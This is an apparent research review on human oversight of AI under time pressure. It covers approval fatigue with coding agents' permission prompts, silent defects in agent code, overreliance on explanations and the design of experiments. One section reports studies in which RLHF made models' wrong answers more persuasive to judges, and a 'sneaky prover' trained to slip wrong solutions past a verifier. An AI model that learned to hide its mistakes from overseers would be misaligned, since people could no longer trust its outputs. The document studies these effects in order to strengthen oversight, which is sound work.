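An average taken late in a long series would favour the prompt, which would be the wrong choice for someone who decides once. Nobody has shown that real explanations behave like this. Zhang's experiment found no significant overall effect of explanations, but with 47 people it could have missed quite a large one. Still, the example shows that a decision's position in the series can change the ranking as well as shift the overall level.

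If Swaroop and colleagues are right that people in the alien clinic needed more than six minutes to learn to check the advice, practice may matter. Those people would have been getting better at checking during the same part of a series in which Zhang's participants were accepting more and more mistakes. Practice may have mattered more in the alien clinic because treatment plans are much harder to check than biographies.

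### Telling the two apart

An experiment could separate complacency from lack of practice by giving everyone the same wrong recommendation after different preparation. One group would see it on their first case. A second group would first do 49 cases without an AI, and a third would do the same 49 with an AI that was nearly always right. If lack of practice is the main problem, the first group should accept the wrong recommendation more often than the second. If people become complacent about the AI, the third group should accept the wrong recommendation more often than the second, even though both have had the same practice.

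Fatigue would affect the second and third groups about equally, which Zhang's comparison of one session with ten could not ensure. A fourth group could do the 49 cases with the AI and then wait a month before the fiftieth. They would be rested, but might still trust the AI as much as before.

To test the effect of surprise, the researchers could tell half of each group when the last case would arrive and have it interrupt the other half during another task. They should also record whether people looked at the evidence that exposed the mistake, perhaps by requiring a click to open it. This would distinguish people who didn't check from those who checked but still accepted the advice. The experiment would need many participants.

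Reanalyzing existing data would be an easier start. In any experiment that randomized the order of cases, some participants received wrong advice on their first case. Their answers to that case would show how people respond before they have practiced with the AI or grown tired of it. They would not show the effect of surprise, because participants in an experiment expect the first case.

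## Approving AI agents' actions and checking their answers in minutes

Fifty cases make a long experiment, but a programmer who works with an AI agent can face as many decisions in a day. An agent in this sense is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. Many agents stop before some of these steps to ask permission. Each permission prompt is a deference query, though it differs from a rare, urgent one on almost every condition:

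| Condition | Rare, urgent query | Permission prompt from a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Months apart | Dozens or hundreds a day |
| Deadline | Fixed | Usually none, but work stops until the person answers |
| Stakes | Serious harm | Mostly trivial, occasionally severe |
| Single-shot decision | Yes | No, a long series of similar decisions |
| Outcome feedback | None | Deleted files are easy to notice, a leaked password is not |

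Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would ask less often as it learned. Coding agents mostly follow fixed rules about which types of action need approval, so they keep asking until the user changes the settings.

### How an agent asks for permission

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, needs the user's approval. The user describes a task, and the agent chooses an action. It reads files without asking. Until August 2026, the default settings required it to wait for approval before changing a file or running a command, though users could tell it not to ask again about certain commands.

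Other agents use a language model to decide which actions need the user's approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent in which a model reviews each proposed action. Its instructions require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and whenever the model is unsure. An ordinary web search doesn't need approval.

People asked to approve an AI agent's recommended action often get almost no explanation of it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. Some refer only to "this action", so the user has to guess what it is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script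 to run.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. It takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. But if 99 in 100 prompts were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all prompts, so a high approval rate alone isn't evidence of careless reviewing.

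The rate also leaves out everything users have exempted from review. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Users reject Claude Code's proposals much more often when it presents a plan for a whole piece of work, turning down 39% of plans. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Someone can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, while they seldom have a reason to reject a harmless command.

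Surveys give more direct evidence of careless approval. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

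In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading passwords and running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them, 61% did this, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

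Developers who knew of the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also less careful than others about six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, and developers in such jobs may differ in other ways, such as by having extra safeguards, so the results don't show that high stakes make people careless. But they are some evidence against expecting high stakes to make overseers careful.

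### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic also measured whether people would notice a dangerous request. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if a tester approved it.

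Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, so overreliance was 86%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a language model that blocks actions it classifies as too risky, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved and would have allowed only six that testers refused.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how trivial prompts affect the response to a serious one. It suggests a large relative effect, since testers became less than a third as likely to refuse.

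But even early in a session, 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, and 50 more prompts raised that by only 12 percentage points. The testers may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", may not have understood the command, or may have cared little about what happened to somebody else's test environment. The study can't separate these explanations.

Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized how many prompts came before the dangerous one. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. The company published the study to justify a change in its product, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which presumably made them easier for the automated reviewer to catch. These are reasons to want an independent replication, but they are unlikely to account for a catch rate of 13.6%.

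People do better when looking for threats is their only task. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, players missed a third of the threats, while the testers missed 86%. The comparison is rough because players chose to take part and judged different commands. An overseer who answers a single query with nothing else to do may be more like a player than a tester, who also has code to finish.

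Some of the game's commands were hard to judge, however carefully someone read the prompt, because it didn't include the relevant fact. For example, reading a certain settings file is harmless on one computer but discloses passwords on another, depending on what the owner keeps in the file.

The testers' behaviour also contrasts with what practitioners say about themselves. In Salerno's survey, 77% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These answers may be sincere even if the same people sometimes approve risky requests by reflex, because they would have to notice that a request is risky before they could check it more carefully.

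### What a stream of trivial prompts could do

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them, for three reasons. First, users have to approve an agent's actions while doing their own work, and after enough prompts they stop paying attention (approval fatigue). Second, over a longer period they lose the skills and the knowledge of the work that they would need to judge the agent. Third, if developers train the agent on users' approvals, the training will reward the confident summaries and easily skimmed plans that tired people approve, which make careful review even less likely.

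This is a position paper with no experiment, and the evidence differs a lot between the steps. Evidence from Anthropic's testers and Salerno's survey supports the first step. For the second step, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They describe the third step as a potential feedback loop and don't claim that anyone has observed the whole loop.

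They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent needs permission for actions it is about to take, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This seems right, but it is still a prediction, because nobody has followed the same users for long enough to see whether their catch rate rises or falls.

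People may stop reading prompts out of habit, or because they have correctly learned that prompts are nearly always harmless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds (both figures are invented). A person who reads every prompt then spends nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command they meet. Skipping the prompts is reasonable if the worst that can happen is an hour spent restoring files from a backup. It is a terrible policy if a command could destroy a company's only copy of its data, but the prompt for that command looks just like the others.

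These two reasons lead to different expectations for a rare, serious query. A person who has learned that one kind of prompt is harmless might still take an unfamiliar alarm seriously, but a habit of dismissing boxes on a screen could carry over to the alarm. Researchers found that testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, when those commands arrived in the usual form. The same might happen with a query that looks different or comes from another system, but that is an inference. If it doesn't, designers could protect serious queries fairly easily by making them look different from routine ones.

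Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, including scheduled breaks, reviewing related actions as a batch, and asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest canaries, known errors that an organisation plants to see whether overseers catch them. Anthropic's swapped command was in effect a canary. Regular canaries would make dangerous prompts less rare and could give overseers the outcome feedback they otherwise lack. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance. When a query is urgent, an overseer might also mistake a real emergency for another test.

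### Fewer prompts, with more at stake

Asking people to set the rules in advance has not solved the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares having people approve each action, having a model review the actions, and having people write standing rules in plain language. Salerno and colleagues had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, and the standing rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than either alternative. People set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them later, and they then approved most of the unwanted actions.

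In August 2026, Anthropic began making its automated reviewer the default on several subscription plans. In this "auto mode", the reviewer blocks any action it classifies as too risky, and the agent usually tries to find a safer way to continue. The user gets involved when the agent prompts them directly, or when the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

This makes permission requests more like the rare query. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an agent takes 100,000 actions. The reviewer would block 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 400 of the harmless ones. If every blocked action went to a person for approval, about one request in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if the person had to approve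 everything, so reading the requests would clearly be worth the effort.

But the person would also have less practice and know less about what the agent had been doing before each request. Anthropic's studies don't show how well people answer the requests that remain under auto mode, although the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

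Some agents don't stop to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that current agents typically work from start to finish, and the user inspects only the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied how people inspect results, first in interviews and then in an experiment.

In interviews, 12 regular users of generative AI, mostly students, described times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. They said they checked less when they were in a hurry, bored by the task or confident in the AI, and when little was at stake. Repeated success made further checking seem pointless. Some had decided not to check, while others realised only afterwards that they hadn't. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

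The interviews suggest that a deadline and high stakes have opposite effects, as the time limit and the fine did in Haduong and Smith's experiment. But twelve people's memories can't show which effect is stronger when both are present, and people can't report lapses they never noticed.

In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

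One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The example supplied with the task might not expose this error, nor might a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They nearly always tried to check, but many checks couldn't have found the defect:

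| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested something that the task's requirements made risky | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the remaining two without a targeted test. So people checked in 92% of the tasks, and 43% of those checks led to a fix. A prompt telling these participants to check would have achieved little, because nearly all of them already did. They needed help deciding what to check. An explanation listing the requirements that the automatic checks had not covered might have helped. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar but didn't test it.

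Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, so low confidence would not have flagged most of the misses. They also spent less time on those tasks, averaging 5.8 minutes compared with 10.8 when they fixed the defect. Participants had no deadline, but a six-minute limit would have cut off many of the successful checks.

More advanced programmers fixed more defects. The rate was 17% for beginners and 57% for the most advanced, though there were only six beginners and seven people in the most advanced group. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so this result does not support the idea that people will learn to supervise agents just by using them.

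After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. The share who did extra checking stayed at about 92%, so the improvement came from better checks. The feedback may have caused the improvement, but practice may have too, because every participant got the results at the same point. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them think there might be a trap.

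A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, an overseer who reviews a system's actions twice a year will have lost any caution from its last failure well before the next review.

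### Checking answers against a clock

Two experiments from 2024 asked people to judge a language model's answers within a time limit. Both used models much weaker than current ones, but unlike the studies of agents, they tested how a model's training affects the people who check its work.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of answers that people approve of. Judges had three to ten minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program. The training made the model no better at either task, but the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

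Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. If a reward depends on what a judge will accept, a model can increase its reward either by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to see. This result is evidence for one part of the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. It requires only that judges can't catch every mistake in the time they have, even if they aren't tired.

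Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to train a model in the opposite direction. They used school mathematics problems, and began with the finding that training a model only to get the right answer can make its written solutions harder to check. They then trained three models against one another:

1. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
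2. A "helpful prover" earned its reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. A "sneaky prover" earned its reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that even a small model could follow. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, so a solution written for a weak checker may also suit an overseer in a hurry. But the same training made people less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the benefit depends on knowing which kind of model wrote the explanation.

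In these experiments, as in a deference query, judges had to accept or reject an answer within a real time limit, without knowing whether it was correct. But the judges expected each case, and nothing serious depended on it. School mathematics is also unusually easy to check line by line.

More recent work with stronger models has looked at how people organise their checking when time is short. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to review the marks that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and check those areas, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

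These were design workshops with four small groups, so they show what people found useful but don't measure how many errors people caught. The preferred strategies also need a batch of cases. An overseer with one query can't skip the easy cases and can't learn from other cases where the system is weak. Someone would have to tell the overseer about those weaknesses beforehand or describe them in the explanation.

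Some of the same researchers also ran a field study of oversight in a real job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), eight tutors spent three months reviewing conversations between an AI learning assistant and the 159 students of a statistics course. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. They disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. Towards the end, the researchers redesigned the interface, which made the work more varied and put the tutors in touch with one another, but the tutors were still unsure whether their comments mattered.

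The tutors' work was neither urgent nor dangerous, and there were only eight of them, all on one course. But they went without outcome feedback for weeks, which no laboratory session can reproduce. In Lu and Yin's experiments, people who got no feedback were badly informed about how far to trust a model. The lack of feedback also gave the tutors less reason to care about their work, and an overseer who has stopped caring may not read even a well-written explanation.

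## What the cases have in common and how to design a valid study

No case reproduces all five conditions of a rare, urgent deference query. The last column shows whether researchers compared different explanations with each other or compared an explanation with no explanation.

| Case | Rare | Deadline | High stakes | Single-shot | No outcome feedback | Explanations compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
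| Patriot crew in Kuwait | Yes | About a minute | Yes | Nearly | No | No |
| Alien clinic (Swaroop and colleagues) | No | Timer, not enforced | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hotel reviews (Haduong and Smith) | No | 30 seconds to earn the bonus | Small fine, in a separate condition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tumour cells (*Stuck on Suggestions*) | No | 10-second countdown | No | No | Probably | No |
| Meals with cognitive forcing (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos) | No | No | No | No | Probably | Only how they appeared |
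| Speed dates (Lu and Yin) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Biographies (Zhang and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Smoke-filled hallway (Robinette, Li and colleagues) | No | Smoke, but no fixed limit | Seemed real | Yes | No | No |
| On-screen evacuation with messages (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues) | No | Countdown | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Defects in an agent's code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | For the first three tasks | No |

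Only the Patriot crew faced a rare query, as no experimenter made participants wait months for one. No case combines a one-time decision with missing feedback, because people in both evacuations had already watched the robot guide them once. Researchers compared explanations in three of the ten cases, but never with both a deadline and serious stakes. Haduong and Smith came closest, but they applied the fine and the time limit to separate sets of reviews.

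To learn whether a condition such as a deadline changes which explanation works best, researchers have to test the same explanations with and without it. Haduong and Smith did this for a time limit and a fine, and the written text lost some of its advantage but stayed the most accurate overall. Ahn and colleagues did it for feedback, and the ranking of their explanations did not change. There is little such evidence for single-shot decisions beyond Zhang's comparison of early and late biographies, which had about a dozen people in each group, and none for rarity.

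### The case for screening with simple tests

A designer with ten candidate explanations can't afford to test them all on emergency staff, but can screen them with cheap tests first and keep the expensive test for the few that do well. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of test. In the most expensive, experts do their real task or a shortened version of it. In the next, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, which allows more participants for less money. The cheapest involves no people and scores an explanation by a formal measure that stands in for quality, such as how few factors it mentions.

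Researchers can do some screening before they choose an explanation. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) imagine a perfect reasoner who knows how often each pattern of facts goes with each outcome. They calculate how well this reasoner would decide without seeing anything about the case and with all the facts on the screen. The difference is the most that explanations could help.

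In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless one scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient has the disease. With real hospital data, the gap between the scores with and without information was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without it, so explanations could improve the decisions. If the gap had been close to zero, there would have been little reason to recruit participants.

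*Use-case-grounded simulations* go further by comparing explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces the participant with a machine-learning model, gives it what a participant would see, and measures how well it can do the task. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied this method to fraud detection. In the simulation, none of the three explanations was better than no explanation, which matched an earlier study with real people. This match is weak support for the method, because a simulation that could never detect a difference would have matched too. However, the paper also reports some association between simulated and human performance across explanations.

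Simple tests with people have worked well in at least one neighbouring field. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) compared experts' rankings of how easy eight Java methods are to understand with measures taken from students, such as how quickly they could work out a method's output from its input. Well-chosen measures roughly reproduced the experts' ranking. But eight methods is a small sample, and the experts gave considered opinions and didn't have to act on the code in an emergency.

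A screen also doesn't need to be as accurate as a final test. If it keeps the top three of ten candidates, it can rank them in the wrong order and still work, as long as the best one is among the three.

### Where screening fails

A screen without the relevant conditions can discard the best explanation. In the invented example of the full page and the single line, the single line trailed the full page by six points with no time limit but led by eight with a one-minute limit. An untimed screen that drops everything more than five points behind the leader would drop the single line. Testing more people wouldn't help, because the result is already accurate for decisions made without a time limit.

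The calculation by Guo and colleagues has the same limitation. A system computes its explanation from the facts and its own prediction, so a perfect reasoner who already has both gains nothing from the explanation. Explanations help only because people can't extract everything from the facts by themselves. A one-minute deadline makes that harder for people but doesn't affect the perfect reasoner, so the calculation gives the same gap with or without the deadline. Guo and colleagues also warn that explanations containing more information may not help people more in practice. Simulated participants have a similar limitation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes replacing people with them as unrealistic for now, because cognitive biases and other factors also affect human decisions.

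Some evidence suggests that such conditions matter. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. A screening test that used easy cases would have favoured an explanation that did not reduce overreliance on hard ones, and queries from an unsure system are likely to be hard. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who argue for simplified tests, also suggest that the time available affects what kind of explanation people need. They recommend that a simplified task keep the factors that matter in the real one, which would include time.

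A screen is safest for removing explanations that would fail under any conditions, such as those that contain factual errors or that nobody understands. Among the rest, it makes sense to keep a variety as well as the top scorers. The final test should include the explanation that is quickest to read, even if it scores lower than others in the screen, and an option with no explanation.

### Two ways to ask about the same plate of food

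Even the wording of the task can change the result. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested the same two explanations in two formats. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was wrong on six.

The inductive explanation showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar, and the deductive explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Every participant who saw explanations saw one kind for twelve meals and the other for the remaining twelve.

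In the first experiment, 183 people were shown the meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers often use this *proxy task* to test whether an explanation makes an AI understandable. In the second experiment, 102 other people made the decision about the meal themselves. The AI gave 65 of them a recommendation with an explanation and 19 a recommendation alone, while the other 18 had no AI.

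| | Inductive (similar plates) | Deductive (ingredients) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding about the meal: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding about the meal: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding about the meal: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preferences and trust ratings both reversed between the proxy task and the real decision. Accuracy in the proxy task did not differ between the explanations, so a designer who relied on it would have had no reason to choose either. In the real decision, accuracy was 15 points higher with similar plates when the AI was wrong (p = 0.01).

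In the proxy task, people happened to prefer the explanation that was better at exposing mistakes, but in the real task they preferred the other one. So making a test more realistic doesn't make opinion a reliable measure. Buçinca and colleagues think people predicting the AI's decision have to study its explanation, whereas people deciding about a meal can follow the recommendation without much thought.

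Overall accuracy in the real task did not differ significantly between the two explanations, because the AI was usually right. As with cognitive forcing, the benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved the same at any error rate, showing similar plates would improve accuracy over the other explanation by less than two points at the experiment's 25% error rate and by six points at 50%. The three-point deficit when the AI was right may be chance, but a test with a mostly accurate AI can still hide the difference that matters most for queries from an unsure one.

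Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But the two formats had separate participants and different pay ($2 and $5), so the format may not explain the whole difference in results. Neither format had a deadline or real stakes, so the experiments support the general worry about test formats but don't show what a deadline would do.

In a further in-person study, eleven people made the real decision while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud probably made them consider the explanations more carefully. Researchers who want to know how an overseer would use an explanation should therefore not ask participants to think aloud.

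### A study with one unannounced query

Suppose researchers want to compare a full page of reasoning with a single line. They could have participants operate a simulated water-treatment plant, where an automatic controller handles most tasks and sometimes requests their approval.

They begin by writing eight situations, each in two versions. In one version of the first situation, the chlorine level really has risen, and the controller rightly proposes to shut off the supply. In the other, it makes the same proposal because a sensor has failed, and a second reading on the same screen is normal. The study then has seven steps:

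1. **Training with known answers.** Participants learn the controls and practise on other kinds of alarm, seeing the right answer after each. They continue until they reach a set standard, so that later mistakes don't come from unfamiliarity with the screen. If they practised on the same kind of fault, the query would just be one more case in a series.
2. **Ordinary work.** For an hour or two, participants do something that occupies them, such as scheduling repairs. The controller runs without asking anything.
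3. **One unannounced query.** It interrupts the work and gives participants 60 seconds to approve or refuse. If they don't answer, the proposal lapses.
4. **Random assignment.** A computer chooses the explanation, the situation and the version. Nobody who deals with the participant knows which ones it chose.
5. **No result.** Nobody tells participants whether they were right. Bonuses have to wait until the study is over, because a payment would give the answer away.
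6. **Scoring.** The researchers know which version each person saw, so they can mark the answer without waiting for consequences. A lapsed query counts as a refusal.
7. **Debriefing.** Participants say what they noticed and whether they had expected a test. Only then do the researchers explain the study's purpose.

The right and wrong versions of the proposals should be equally common. If every proposal were wrong, the best-scoring explanation might be one that frightened people into refusing. With half of each, someone who refuses everything scores 50%, the same as someone who approves everything. The researchers should still report wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, since an explanation can reduce one by increasing the other.

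A real system should write the explanations for both versions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that language models may change their style when they are wrong, for instance by applying pressure instead of giving information, and people could learn to notice this. If the researchers wrote the explanations, they might remove this clue or add one that real overseers wouldn't have.

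One query per person gives little data, so researchers can collect more than the decision itself. Immediately after the decision, they can ask participants how likely they thought it was that the proposal was right. They can also log whether participants looked at the second reading. Asking about either before the decision would use up time before the deadline and prompt participants to think.

### What participants must know

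In Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, the central argument is that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. For the plant, this means telling participants four things:

- which answers they can give, and what happens if they give none
- which states the plant could be in
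- what each combination of answer and state earns or costs
- how often proposals have been right, or enough solved examples to estimate it

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments from the survey by Lai and colleagues. Their standard applied to 39 of them, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and three of those ten did not do so in every condition. Researchers clearly judged answers by the same rule that determined participants' pay in only seven of the 39.

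The cost of each mistake changes the best answer. Suppose that approving a wrong proposal costs a participant $8 and refusing a right one costs $2. If p is the chance that the proposal is right, approving loses 8 × (1 − p) on average and refusing loses 2 × p. Approving is better only when p is above 80%. Someone who thinks the proposal is 70% likely to be right should refuse it, and a study that counts only correct answers will mark that person wrong 70% of the time. If the researchers don't state the costs, some participants will assume that both mistakes are equally bad and approve. The researchers then can't tell whether these participants misread the evidence or assumed different costs.

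The same reasoning makes overreliance harder to measure. A person who accepts a proposal that looked 95% likely to be right has decided well even if it turns out to be wrong. Researchers can count that as a failure of judgement only if they put evidence of the mistake where the participant could find it. The second chlorine reading provides that evidence.

Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating a study before running it. A simple check is to see how blanket policies would fare. These are the average losses when half of the proposals are right:

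| Policy | Each mistake costs $5 | Wrong approval $8, wrong refusal $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| Approve everything | $2.50 | $4.00 |
| Judge correctly 75% of the time, for right and wrong proposals alike | $1.25 | $1.25 |

With the unequal costs, someone who refuses every proposal loses less than a fairly good judge, so a sensible participant might ignore the explanation. A real system with such costs may not need to ask. The researchers could avoid the problem by making the costs equal, or by keeping them unequal and making 80% of the proposals right. In the second design, approving everything and refusing everything each lose $1.60 on average and the judge loses $0.80, but only one participant in five gets a wrong proposal.

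Their definition of a decision problem excludes a study in which everyone sees the same single case, because participants would have no variation to respond to. Each person can see just one case if different people see different cases. Using eight situations provides this variation and reduces the risk that one odd case decides the result.

The standard doesn't apply to every conclusion. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that people do better in one condition than in another, even if participants knew too little to find the best answer. A designer who only wants to rank two explanations could give participants less information. But without that information, participants would guess at the rules in different ways, making a real difference between the explanations harder to detect.

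### Concealment, stakes and experts

Participants can be told how queries work and still be surprised by one, because they needn't be told when it will come or that the study is about explanations. Anthropic did something similar when it inserted one dangerous command into a coding session. Its testers knew they were in a study but not what it would measure.

Before people agree to take part, researchers should tell them that the plant is simulated and that some details will be held back until the end. Participants should be able to withdraw their data afterwards. A staged fire involves much more deception, so an ethics board could reasonably ask whether an experiment on a screen would be enough.

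Participants may also tell each other about the sessions, especially if they are colleagues, so it helps to run the sessions close together and ask people not to discuss them. Some participants will still guess that the query is a test. The researchers should ask about this at the debriefing but keep those people in the main analysis. If one explanation makes the query look more like a test, excluding people who suspected it would remove different kinds of people from each group.

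People may also be reluctant to admit that they didn't check. Dissanayake and colleagues dealt with this in their interviews by telling participants that there were no right or wrong answers and that people sometimes keep working with an AI while doing little checking. The same approach would suit a debriefing.

High stakes are harder to imitate. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), the 28 people working under raised stakes accepted more wrong advice than the 24 under low stakes, and performed no better. The difference in accepted advice is barely significant, and in the maze experiments a larger bonus reduced overreliance, so researchers cannot assume they know which way more money will change behaviour. If mistakes reduced a donation to charity, someone other than the participant would at least bear the loss. In either case, researchers should state the size of the payment rather than call it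 "high stakes".

Experts already have some stake in the kind of task being studied. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) criticises studies in which crowdworkers make decisions such as college admissions, because people with no stake, interest or experience in a task make less effort than its real users would. It adds that the most consistent findings typically come from studies whose tasks closely match the participants' own work.

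Experts may not be needed at every stage, since students ranked code much as experts did, although reading code was already familiar to those students. For the plant, trained lay people could do the screening and real operators could do the final test. Organisations that already hold regular simulator sessions could include the query in one, which would solve much of the recruitment problem and make the interruption more natural.

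### How many people the study needs

A single decision per person makes the study expensive. These calculations assume the usual standards, a 5% two-sided test and 80% power, which means that a real difference of the stated size has an 80% chance of producing a significant result. For two groups with proportions p₁ and p₂ correct,

People per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

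If 60% of people answer correctly with one explanation and 75% with the other, the study needs about 150 people per group to detect the difference (7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 149).

An ordinary experiment would get ten scored decisions from each person. Ten decisions by one person are worth less than ten by different people, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.3, the number of people shrinks by the factor

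[1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3] ÷ 10 = 0.37

and about 56 per group are enough. Even an unlimited number of decisions would only bring this down to about 45, because the factor can't fall below the correlation.

To test whether a deadline changes one explanation's advantage over another, researchers need four groups, so that each explanation is shown with and without the deadline. They then compare the advantage under the deadline with the advantage without it. Each of these estimates has its own random error, so detecting a 15-point change in the advantage takes about 300 people in each group.

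| What the study should detect | Scored decisions per person | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% correct against 75% | 1 | 150 | 300 |
| 60% correct against 75% | 10 | 56 | 112 |
| A 15-point change in the advantage when a condition is added | 1 | 300 | 1,200 |

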